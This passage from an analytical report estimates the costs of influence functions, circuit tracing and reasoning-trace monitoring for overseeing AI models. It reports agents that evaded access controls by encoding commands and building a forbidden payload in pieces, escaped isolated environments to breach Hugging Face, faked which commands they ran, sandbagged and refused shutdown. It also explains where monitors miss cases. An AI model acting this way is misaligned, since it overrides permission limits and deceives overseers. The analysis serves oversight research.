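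The filter discards documents that influenced the model but share few words with the query, and these are often the ones that matter for generalisation. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence in an unfiltered search was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal talks with its crew before a dangerous engine firing. The scene shares few words with the query. The filter also makes comparisons between queries hard to interpret, since two queries may lead to different documents only because the text search matched different words.

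The alternative is query batching, in which the software calculates each document's gradient once, compares it with many queries, and then discards it. This works because the gradient doesn't depend on the query. But it takes a lot of memory, because each query has its own list of numbers, as long as the list of weights being analysed. Grosse and colleagues compressed these lists by keeping only the 32 strongest patterns in each weight matrix, which changed the scores very little and let them hold hundreds of queries in memory at once. All the queries have to be ready before the pass begins, so anyone with a new question afterwards has to run another pass or wait for the next batch.

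Even with batching, Grosse and colleagues could search only a sample of the corpus. To decide how large it had to be, they scanned about 5 million sequences and fitted a curve to the highest scores. They then estimated how many random sequences they would need to scan to find ten as influential as the text filter's top ten. The estimate for most queries was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens, to be safe. By the formula above, one pass with the 52-billion-parameter model would take nearly 900 H100-hours, however many queries shared it. They acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found.

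Fine-tuning data are much easier to search in full. For example, *Usable XAI* (2024) applied the same EK-FAC method to fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### Storing compressed gradients

Storing gradients would avoid recalculating them for each new batch of queries, but full gradients are far too large to store. For OLMo 3 7B, each example's gradient would take 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and 2.2 million of them would take 31 petabytes.

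LoGra, a method from 2024, stores a compressed version of each gradient. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, with one row per output and one column per input. LoGra multiplies it on both sides by fixed random matrices, which combine the rows into fewer rows and the columns into fewer columns. Reducing both by a factor of 128 leaves one number for every 16,384 in the original. This random mixing roughly preserves the products between gradients, which the influence formula uses. LoGra also estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients, so it never uses the full H.

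Li, Le and colleagues tested LoGra on OLMo 3 7B and its 2.2 million training examples. The stored gradients took up 1,639 GiB, and once these had been saved, scoring every example against 1,000 queries took 13 minutes. On GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, the researchers could also compare LoGra with EK-FAC. LoGra processed 487 queries in three and a half minutes using 575 GiB of stored gradients. EK-FAC gave more accurate scores and stored only 2.1 GiB of curvature data, but it took 20 hours because it had to recalculate the training gradients.

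Compression loses information, and storing more values gives better scores. In practice, though, LoGra can store only roughly 100,000 values per layer, because each layer's curvature table grows with the square of that number.

TrackStar, also from 2024, stores gradients in a similar way. It also corrects for the state of the training algorithm, uses a curvature estimate suited to the task, and rescales each gradient. Its developers used it to search a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, without a text filter or sampling. By the formula above, the gradient pass alone would take about 4,300 H100-hours.

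LoRIF compresses LoGra's output again. A matrix of gradients often resembles the product of one column and one row, so Li, Le and colleagues store only the column and the row. This reduces a compressed matrix of 688 by 256 numbers from 176,128 values to 944. They also describe the curvature using only its strongest few hundred directions, which removes LoGra's limit. At LoGra's level of random mixing, the OLMo store shrank from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 queries fell from 13 minutes to 36 seconds, with a small loss of quality. With much less mixing, LoRIF scored better than LoGra using a store of 647 GiB.

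The column-and-row approximation is crude. It keeps only 31–39% of the squared size of OLMo's compressed gradients and 55–74% of Apertus's. Truncating the examples also loses information, because text beyond the first 512 or 1,024 tokens cannot affect the scores.

None of this reduces the gradient pass. Preparing the Apertus store took between 186 and 200 hours on two chips with LoRIF, compared with 180 hours for LoGra. LoRIF's most accurate Apertus setting saves about four minutes per 1,000 queries, so it would have to answer about 295,000 queries to make up for the extra preparation time. LoRIF answers each further question in under a second, but a team with only a few questions still has to do the preparation first.

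### Estimating influence without gradients

A method that runs only a forward pass on each document can use a third as much compute as one that calculates gradients, because it skips the backward pass. Grosse and colleagues mention such a method and dismiss the saving as a small constant factor. The simplest forward-only approach compares the model's activations on the query with its activations on each training document. Li, Le and colleagues needed 17 GiB and seven seconds to do this for 1,000 queries on OLMo. However, similar activations show that the model represents two texts alike, not that training on one made the other more likely.

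Bayesian influence functions replace the curvature calculation with sampling. The software makes many small random changes to the trained weights, with the largest changes in directions where the training loss is flattest. After each change, it records the loss on every candidate document and the log-probability of the completion. If a document's loss tends to fall when the log-probability rises, the document has a positive influence. For small changes, the covariance between the loss and the log-probability gives the same answer as the formula, apart from sign and scale, and doesn't require inverting H. But every sample needs a forward pass over all the candidates. Three samples take as much compute as one gradient pass, and a reliable covariance needs many more. Sampling therefore suits a small set of documents better than a whole corpus.

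Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, work with groups of training examples. They assign each example to several of a few hundred overlapping subsets, and for each subset k they train a small add-on that shifts the frozen model's outputs:

```
õ_k(x) = o(x) + B(h(x)) · a_k
```

Here o(x) is the model's original output scores for the possible next tokens, h(x) is its activations at one layer, B is a small network shared by all subsets, and a_k is a matrix specific to subset k. Training rewards the add-on for improving predictions on its own subset and penalises it for altering predictions elsewhere. A further term encourages the effects of different subsets to add up. The add-on is meant to imitate the effect of extra training on each subset without retraining the model.

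To answer a query, the software applies each add-on in turn and records how much it changes the loss. It then uses the list of examples in each subset to look for the smallest set of examples that could explain all these changes, much like finding a few faulty items by testing mixed batches. If only about 50 of 11.4 million examples matter, around 600 subsets should be enough in principle. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 in their largest setting.

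For a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens, answering 500 queries took 9.9 hours on one H100, including nine hours to train the add-ons. A full gradient pass over the same corpus would take about 84 H100-hours, using the formula above. Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE was five times faster than LoGra on this model, but they extrapolated LoGra's time from a partial run.

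Some of the saving probably comes from processing less text. At 50% efficiency, an H100 could run a forward pass over only about a third of the 18.2 billion tokens in nine hours.

The method also depends on influence being concentrated in a few examples. STRIDE found about 55 influential examples per query for the pretrained models, but its solver is biased toward short lists, so this is weak evidence that the true number is small. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread much more widely. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They scanned millions of sequences, so that 1% is tens of thousands. If influence is spread that widely in larger models, STRIDE would need far more subsets or would have to leave out most of the influence. Dagli and colleagues tried STRIDE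 on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters but present those results only as examples.

### Reading the top documents

Every method produces a ranked list of documents, and somebody has to work out what the top ones have in common. This takes less specialised skill than reading an attribution graph. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to summarise the top few sequences for seven queries and explain how each related to the query. The workers knew nothing else about the experiment and found most of the sequences relevant.

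A 512-token sequence is a little under 400 words. If reading one and taking notes takes three minutes, the top 20 sequences for a query take an hour, and a hundred queries take two and a half working weeks. That is about half the lowest estimate for tracing circuits on a hundred short prompts. The three minutes is an assumption, and it includes time for summarising but not for checking.

Checking is harder because relevance and influence are different. When OLMo 2 7B completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be silenced", the document STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown. The reader has to decide whether the model learned something from that text or the method matched the word "shutdown". Some high scores also come from just a few tokens in a long sequence. Grosse and colleagues found that these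 sequences often looked irrelevant and marked them as spurious, but could not tell whether the cause was an error in the algorithm or a real effect.

The best check in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" was to write artificial training sequences, change one detail at a time, and calculate the influence of each version. For a made-up fact about the first president of the "Republic of Astrobia", the variations reworded the sentence, removed the name or reversed the order. Each version needs only one more gradient, computed on a short sequence, so the check mainly takes the time of a person who can think of the right variations.

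Language models can do some of the reading. Li, Le and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the top document for 1,000 queries on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). LoRIF's documents averaged 3.0 for OLMo and 2.9 for Apertus, and LoGra's averaged 2.5 and 2.2. A judge like this could discard obvious failures cheaply, but it scores documents higher when they resemble the query, so it might also discard the scene with Hal.

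### The largest scales so far

The table gives the size of the main published runs. The LoGra and LoRIF rows and the EK-FAC row for GPT-2 small come from Li, Le and colleagues, who used H200 chips. Figures marked "calculated" use the 6 · N · D formula at 50% efficiency and cover only the gradient pass.

| Method | Model | Data searched | Training stage | Storage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
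| EK-FAC, batched queries | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens | Pretraining, sample only | Curvature data, no training gradients | About 900 H100-hours (calculated) |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 small, 124 million | 233,000 sequences, 119 million tokens | Pretraining, all | 2.1 GiB | 7 hours, then 20 hours for 487 queries |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | Over 160 billion tokens | Pretraining, all | Compressed gradients | About 4,300 H100-hours (calculated) |
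| LoGra | OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 million examples | Fine-tuning only | 1,639 GiB | 68 hours, then 13 minutes per 1,000 queries |
| LoGra | Apertus 70B | 3.8 million examples | Fine-tuning only | 1,815 GiB | 180 hours on two chips, then 18 minutes per 1,000 queries |
| LoRIF | OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 million examples | Fine-tuning only | 81–647 GiB | 68–72 hours, then 0.6–8 minutes per 1,000 queries |
| LoRIF | Apertus 70B | 3.8 million examples | Fine-tuning only | 334–1,335 GiB | 186–200 hours on two chips, then 4–14 minutes per 1,000 queries |
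| STRIDE | 1.38 billion | Corpus of 18.2 billion tokens | Pretraining, probably part | 8.4 GiB of chip memory at peak | 9.9 hours on one H100 for 500 queries |

As of late 2026, LoRIF's run on Apertus used the largest model in the table, and TrackStar's run used the most data. Li, Le and colleagues believe their LoRIF index is the first reusable index of its kind for a model of that size, but its 3.8 million examples contain at most 1.9 billion tokens. TrackStar's gradient pass would have taken about nine times as much arithmetic as LoRIF's, even though TrackStar's model was smaller.

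Developers now train frontier models on tens of trillions of tokens. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is about 125 times the size of TrackStar's and more than 10,000 times the size of the Apertus fine-tuning set. If LoRIF's smaller Apertus index grew in proportion, it would fill about 3.7 petabytes, and the same machine would take nearly four weeks to answer 1,000 queries. Many machines could share that work, but the gradient pass would be a bigger obstacle, taking about 4.7 million H100-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

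A laboratory could search a random 1% of the corpus for about 1% of the cost of pretraining. That should reveal the common kinds of influential document, but it would miss 99% of the rare ones, and a few rare documents can have unusually high influence scores.

Computing gradients takes far less compute for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the emergent misalignment experiment were 500 tokens long, a gradient pass over all of them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than one H100-hour. A forecast would also have required estimating the curvature and deciding which answers to test, but the compute needed for the gradients would not have stopped anyone from attempting one.

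## What does it cost to read reasoning traces?

Reading traces requires no transcoder or gradients. A reasoning model writes its trace as part of its normal work, so the only extra computation is running a monitor to read it. This takes little enough computation that OpenAI has run a monitor over its internal coding agents for months. Human time is harder to supply, because someone has to check what the monitor flags.

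### From a trace to a reviewed case

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how companies monitor agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line. A company keeps a transcript of each run. A monitor reads the transcript, following a prompt that lists the conduct to look for, and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers read the flagged transcripts, judge whether the conduct is concerning, and decide how to respond. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so it can't stop the first harmful step.

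LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI agent that received an "Access is denied" error and speculated about the security controls behind it. The agent tried to get past them by encoding its commands and building a forbidden payload in small pieces, then found a permitted solution. A human reviewer would need to know what the user had asked for, because OpenAI found that users often inadvertently encourage such attempts.

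### Setting up a monitor

The one-time setup requires a prompt, some labelled test cases and work to adjust the prompt to fit them. The prompt may not need to be written from scratch. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) published one in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that any capable language model can use to rate whether a person could follow a trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They tested the prompt by deliberately damaging traces and checking whether the ratings changed.

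Writing test cases takes more work. To find out how often a monitor catches misconduct, OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. OpenAI also built a suite of 13 monitorability evaluations. For some, human experts had to list every valid way of solving a problem so that the researchers could test whether a monitor identified the one the model had used.

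Other developers can now reuse much of this work. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the suite's datasets and the code for its main score, g-mean². In its basic form, this score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it does not flag.

Their release also shows how a careless test can mislead. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. They run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without. The original method kept every problem on which the change appeared to have an effect, but chance alone produces an apparent effect about half the time. As a result, traces seemed to become less informative about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance)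 during one of OpenAI's training runs, when the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score.

Such a test takes little compute. Running 1,000 problems 60 times each, at 5,000 tokens a run, would take about 33 H100-hours for a model with 100 billion parameters.

### The cost per token

Reading and writing take only forward passes, so a monitor with P parameters that reads T_read tokens and writes T_write tokens of its own reasoning and verdict costs

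```
C ≈ 2 · P · (T_read + T_write)
```

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and P counts only those. A monitor that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read a 20,000-token transcript, which takes eight seconds on an H100. At that rate, one H100 can process 450 such transcripts an hour.

The same formula applies to the agent, so if a monitor reads everything once, the ratio of its arithmetic to the agent's equals the ratio of their sizes. Reading takes less chip time than this ratio suggests, because a chip can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to generate new text one token at a time. The formula underestimates the arithmetic for very long transcripts because it omits comparing each token with all the earlier ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, these comparisons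 double the total at about 107,000 tokens.

Storing the transcripts costs very little. At about four bytes per token, 30 million transcripts of this length would fill 2.4 terabytes, so a laboratory can keep them and reread them when it has a new question. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI reread the traces from one training run and found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden tools increasingly often as training went on.

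### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and it reads both the agents' tool use and their reasoning. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covers the company's standard internal deployments. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 it had been running for five months and had analysed tens of millions of trajectories (complete agent runs).

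The system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none reached the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The human reviewers received around seven alerts a day.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.4 or the computing bill. If there were 30 million trajectories of 20,000 tokens each, and the monitor used 100 billion parameters, reading them all would have taken about 67,000 H100-hours, or eighteen chips running continuously for five months. The true figure could be several times higher, especially since Ellis reports that the monitor ran at maximum reasoning effort, so it also wrote a lot.

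The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Anthropic has been more selective, according to an account of its August 2026 Risk Report at ai.rud.is (2026). About half of the tokens from its agents reached a monitor that reads both prompts and responses. The sampling rate for traffic outside the main categories was 0.02%. After a second stage filtered out false positives, researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

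### Covering every agent that uses tools

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack came from a research workload, and OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on coding work and largely left out research. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the reasoning in all workloads where a model is connected to tools. It has already extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations for its frontier models.

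Reinforcement learning generates a huge number of traces, but monitoring them can take much less computation than writing them and training on them. Training on a trace takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so a monitor as large as the model, reading every token once, would add about a quarter to the total. A monitor a tenth of the size would add 2.5%. OpenAI says it is investing "significantly more compute resources" in this kind of monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Alex Heath in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that it had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Neither statement includes an amount.

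The new procedure also requires staff at all hours. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them day or night. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Keeping one person available around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. A pause can also waste a lot of compute. Stopping a training run on 10,000 chips for two hours wastes 20,000 chip-hours.

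OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight about a known incident, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised elsewhere. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that spotting misconduct in one trajectory is very different from raising useful alerts across millions. Someone also has to act on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted the company on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

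### False alarms

Serious misconduct is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If p is the share of runs that contain misconduct, TPR the share of those that the monitor flags, and FPR the share of innocent runs that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

```
p · TPR / ( p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR )
```

Suppose a lab has a million agent runs a week, and ten of them contain serious misconduct. Its monitor catches 90% of those ten but also flags 1% of the runs without misconduct. Reviewers would receive nine real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 1,700 hours a week, enough work for 42 full-time reviewers. The monitor itself would need about 2,200 H100-hours a week, or about 13 chips running continuously.

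Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.005% would leave about 50 false alarms and ten hours of reviewing. OpenAI seems to have achieved a similar rate for its coding agents, with 1,000 alerts among at least 20 million trajectories, or 0.005% at most. But a low alert rate is only useful if the monitor still catches the real cases, and a laboratory can always reduce alerts by raising the threshold and missing more of those cases.

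The usual scores don't show this difference in labour. In the example, g-mean² would rise only from 0.89 to 0.90 while the reviewing fell by a factor of about 170. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.005%, a laboratory would also need to test the same monitor on about 60,000 innocent runs without a false alarm. Reading those runs would take the monitor about 130 H100-hours.

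Most companies therefore put more automated stages between the monitor and the reviewers. OpenAI's expanded system includes "multi-stage automated investigators", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Each stage saves labour but can discard real cases. If a monitor catches 90% of attacks, a filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the company acts on only about 65% of attacks. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

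Anthropic has also searched old records in stages. To find cybersecurity incidents in test runs that turned out to have internet access, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, a 100-billion-parameter monitor would have needed about 530,000 H100-hours to read all of them and about 10,000 to read only the 9.2 million. The saving depends on knowing what to look for, and few kinds of misconduct leave a trace as easy to search for as a web address.

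Simple records of where transcripts came from can also remove many false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of chats, rather than reasoning traces, in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

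### Longer tasks

Agents now work for longer, so the monitor has more to read. It also has to look for misconduct across steps, because an agent can split it into several that each look harmless, as the coding agent did when it built its payload in pieces. OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after its staff began using it and new kinds of failure appeared. It added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

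The compute needed to read a whole trajectory depends on when the monitor reads it. If an agent takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that waits until the end reads 100,000 tokens. A monitor that checks each action before it is taken, rereading the trajectory from the start each time, reads about 10 million. Saving the monitor's intermediate results avoids most of this repetition but uses chip memory for every agent still running.

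Skipping the longest runs would save the most compute, but it would be a mistake. In the hacking test, OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance of reasoning tokens were more likely to join the unauthorised message board that agents used to coordinate.

A detailed investigation of long traces can be very expensive. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers studied the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covered experiments and the analysis of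 the messages.

In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it ran. METR found only small-scale cases, but a reviewer who suspects that a transcript is false has to compare it with other logs.

### Paying for a better monitor

A lab can spend more on the monitor by using a larger model or letting it reason for longer. OpenAI compared many monitors of the same GPT-5 Thinking agent and found that larger, more capable models generally did better. Reasoning models also improved when they thought for longer. In the cost formula, a larger monitor raises P and longer thinking raises T_write.

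With o4-mini as the agent, OpenAI gave monitors the reasoning trace alone, the actions and answer alone, or everything. Monitors improved faster with more reasoning effort when they could see the trace. A laboratory that withholds the trace from its monitor therefore gets less from this extra spending, though these results concern one agent and a set of artificial tests.

OpenAI also tried asking the agent follow-up questions after it had finished, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and giving the monitor the reasoning that the agent wrote in response. This helped the monitor across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, mostly when the original run had used little reasoning, and repeating the question helped more. Giving the monitor only the agent's reply, without the reasoning, helped less. Because the questions come after the run, a laboratory can limit the extra compute to runs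 that already look suspicious. OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking in its activations and write less of it down. A smaller model can often reach similar performance by reasoning for longer. This makes it easier to monitor, because there is more reasoning to read, but it has to generate more tokens.

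OpenAI tested this by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It found that a smaller model at high effort could roughly match the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the drawback of choosing the smaller model, which is either the extra compute needed to run it for longer or a small loss of capability compared with using the same compute on the larger one.

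Suppose that a model with 400 billion parameters solves a task in 5,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion needs 30,000. The larger model uses 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the smaller one 6 × 10¹⁵, which is 50% more. The smaller model also gives the monitor six times as much to read. If the monitor has 100 billion parameters, its compute rises from 1 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the total for agent and monitor rises from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 12 × 10¹⁵. These token counts are invented, but the increase in compute will generally be larger for a monitored system than for the agent alone.

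Users may also have to wait longer for an answer, and OpenAI did not include this delay in its comparison. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was out of line with the others, so the size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI also measured capability on the same broad kinds of task it had used in training. The tax would be higher if a smaller model fell further behind on unfamiliar work, which it might.

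## How do the bills compare on one frontier-sized model?

The published runs used models of very different sizes, so their costs are hard to set side by side. Take instead one invented model with 200 billion active parameters (those that take part in processing each token), 100 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Unless a source is named, every total for this model is arithmetic from the following assumptions, at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour:

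- For influence estimation, the laboratory calculates one gradient per 2,048-token sequence and compresses it to 65,536 numbers of 2 bytes each.
- For circuit analysis, it trains a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on 16 billion tokens, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. About 100 features are active on each token.
- For trace reading, a monitor with 20 billion parameters reads each trace once and writes only a short verdict. A trace is 100,000 tokens long.

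### Before the first question

The formulas from the earlier sections give these fixed costs:

```
gradient pass:  6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³)                           = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP
transcoder:     6 × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁷) × 16,384 × (1 + 101/2)   = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP
monitor tests:  2 × (2 × 10¹¹ + 2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸)                 = 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP
```

The gradient pass would take as much compute as training the model did, about 13.3 million H100-hours, or eight weeks on 10,000 chips. Compression then turns 9.8 billion gradients, each with 200 billion numbers, into an index of 1.3 petabytes.

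That index is probably too small. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TrackStar, reports an 87-terabyte index for 365 million passages averaging only about 440 tokens. This works out at 4 bytes per number. The same index for 20 trillion tokens would fill about 11 petabytes. The researchers stopped at 65,536 numbers per passage for lack of memory, while results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving, so a model 25 times larger might need longer lists.

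Training the transcoder takes 1.35 million H100-hours, or less than six days on the same 10,000 chips. It has 25 trillion parameters, about 25 times the total that Google DeepMind (2025) reported for all the tools in Gemma Scope 2. At 2 bytes each, the parameters would fill the memory of more than 600 H100s, and training would need memory for other data too.

Recording the inputs and outputs of all 100 MLPs for 16 billion tokens would take another 52 petabytes at one byte per number, or 40 times the gradient index. The laboratory could delete these activations after training the transcoders. It could also recalculate them as needed during training with the library from Draye and colleagues, which would take about 3,600 H100-hours per pass through the text. Recalculating them would still require a large buffer, because Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders perform significantly worse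 unless the training tokens are shuffled.

The monitor needs almost no up-front compute by comparison. Running the same 1,000-problem test as in the previous section, 300 million tokens in all, takes 73 H100-hours including the monitor's reading (third line of the calculation).

### Each further question

Reading a 100,000-token trace takes 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or eight seconds on an H100. The formula leaves out comparisons between tokens, which could double or triple the time at that length.

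Once the index exists, an influence query requires computing one new gradient and comparing it with all the stored ones. The gradient takes about two seconds for a 1,000-token query. Most of the comparison time is spent reading 1.3 petabytes from disk, which would take 36 hours at 10 gigabytes a second. If this kept one H100 occupied, an urgent query run alone would use 36 H100-hours, while 1,000 queries run together would use about 0.04 H100-hours each.

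Attribution graphs are harder to budget for because the cost of a full one grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a model with N parameters, a prompt of n tokens needs 100 · n backward passes, each covering up to n tokens:

```
C_full = (100 · n) × (2 · N · n) = 200 · N · n²
```

On the invented model, a full graph takes about 22 H100-hours for 1,000 tokens and about 220,000 H100-hours for 100,000 tokens. The larger figure is a sixth of what the transcoder took.

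Building only the most important part of the graph removes one of the two factors of n. If the software stops after K features, the cost becomes

```
C_capped = K × (2 · N · n)
```

which grows only in proportion to length. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs of Gemma 2 2B to judge whether generated code is correct, caps them at 8,192 features. With that cap, the 1,000-token graph falls from 22 H100-hours to 1.8, and the 100,000-token graph from 220,000 to 182.

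The long graph would then include only about one in 1,200 active features. *CodeCircuit* gives little evidence of how much the omissions would matter, because its experiments skip prompts longer than 550 characters (roughly 140 tokens), and at that length the cap would still keep more than half of the features.

Two other papers reduce the work by tracing selectively. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) traces only the strongest connections backward from the output and builds a separate sparse graph for each reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in the reasoning. Capped graphs for 20 tokens spread evenly through the 100,000-token trace would take about 1,800 H100-hours. Graphs for 1,000 reasoning steps, one per step, would take about 91,000 H100-hours,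 so even with the cap, researchers have to know which steps are worth explaining.

### Where the ranking changes

The total cost of answering q questions is

```
total = fixed cost + q × marginal cost
```

The table also includes two cheaper versions of influence estimation, one that searches a random 1% of the pretraining corpus and one that searches a billion tokens of fine-tuning data and no pretraining data. Expert hours include the time of people who interpret the results, but not of the engineers who build each system.

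| Approach | Fixed cost (H100-hours) | One further question | Marginal cost (H100-hours) | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace monitor | 73 | One 100,000-token trace | 0.002 | 10 minutes per alert (assumed) |
| Influence, fine-tuning data | 670 | One 1,000-token query, in a batch | 0.001 | About 1 (assumed) |
| Influence, 1% of pretraining data | 133,000 | The same | 0.001 | About 1 (assumed) |
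| Circuit analysis | 1.35 million | One 1,000-token graph | 22 full, 1.8 capped | 2–3 for a short prompt, more for a long one |
| Influence, all pretraining data | 13.3 million | One 1,000-token query, in a batch | 0.04 | About 1 (assumed) |

A question means something different in each row. The monitor assesses a whole run, an influence query ranks documents for one completion, and a graph explains one token. A laboratory therefore can't replace a graph with a trace reading just because it's cheaper.

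The monitor would have to read about 600 million traces, or about 60 trillion tokens, before it cost as much as the transcoder. That is three times the size of the training corpus. A company that monitored only its own agents might never reach that many traces, but one that monitored all its customers' traffic could. For constant coverage, the number of traces therefore matters much more than the cost of setting up the monitor.

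Circuit analysis needs about 12 million fewer H100-hours up front than a search of the whole pretraining corpus, but each graph takes more compute than a query. With full graphs of 1,000 tokens, circuit analysis uses more compute in total after about 540,000 questions. Capping the graphs raises that number to 6.7 million. Full graphs of 100,000 tokens lower it to only 54, so they are not worth planning for.

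Human labour makes the first two crossing points irrelevant. If an H100-hour costs $2 and an expert hour $100, the transcoder costs $2.7 million and the gradient pass $27 million. A full 1,000-token graph costs $44 to compute and $250 to interpret, at two and a half hours of reading. The two methods' total costs are now equal at about 123,000 questions, but tracing that many circuits by hand would take more than 150 working years. Circuit analysis is therefore cheaper for any number of questions that people could get through, because its fixed cost is lower, though agents that read graphs reliably would change this.

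The hour allowed for an influence query assumes that the top documents are worth reading. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When each fact came from a single document, EK-FAC found that document 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, its top 50 results included only 45% of them. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Real pretraining data repeat common facts far more than 50 times, so each useful answer may take several queries and several hours.

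A laboratory can also trace circuits without a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues expect that graphs built from raw MLP neurons would still yield plenty of insights, and Arora and colleagues use a tracer, benchmarked on Llama 3.1 8B, that collects neuron activations directly. Skipping the transcoder would save the 1.35 million H100-hours on the invented model. At 1.8 H100-hours each, up to about 370 graphs would take less compute than even the fine-tuning search. However, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so extra expert hours would offset some of the saving.

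### What survives a new checkpoint

Developers soon train a model further, and each new checkpoint requires repeating some of the preparation for each method.

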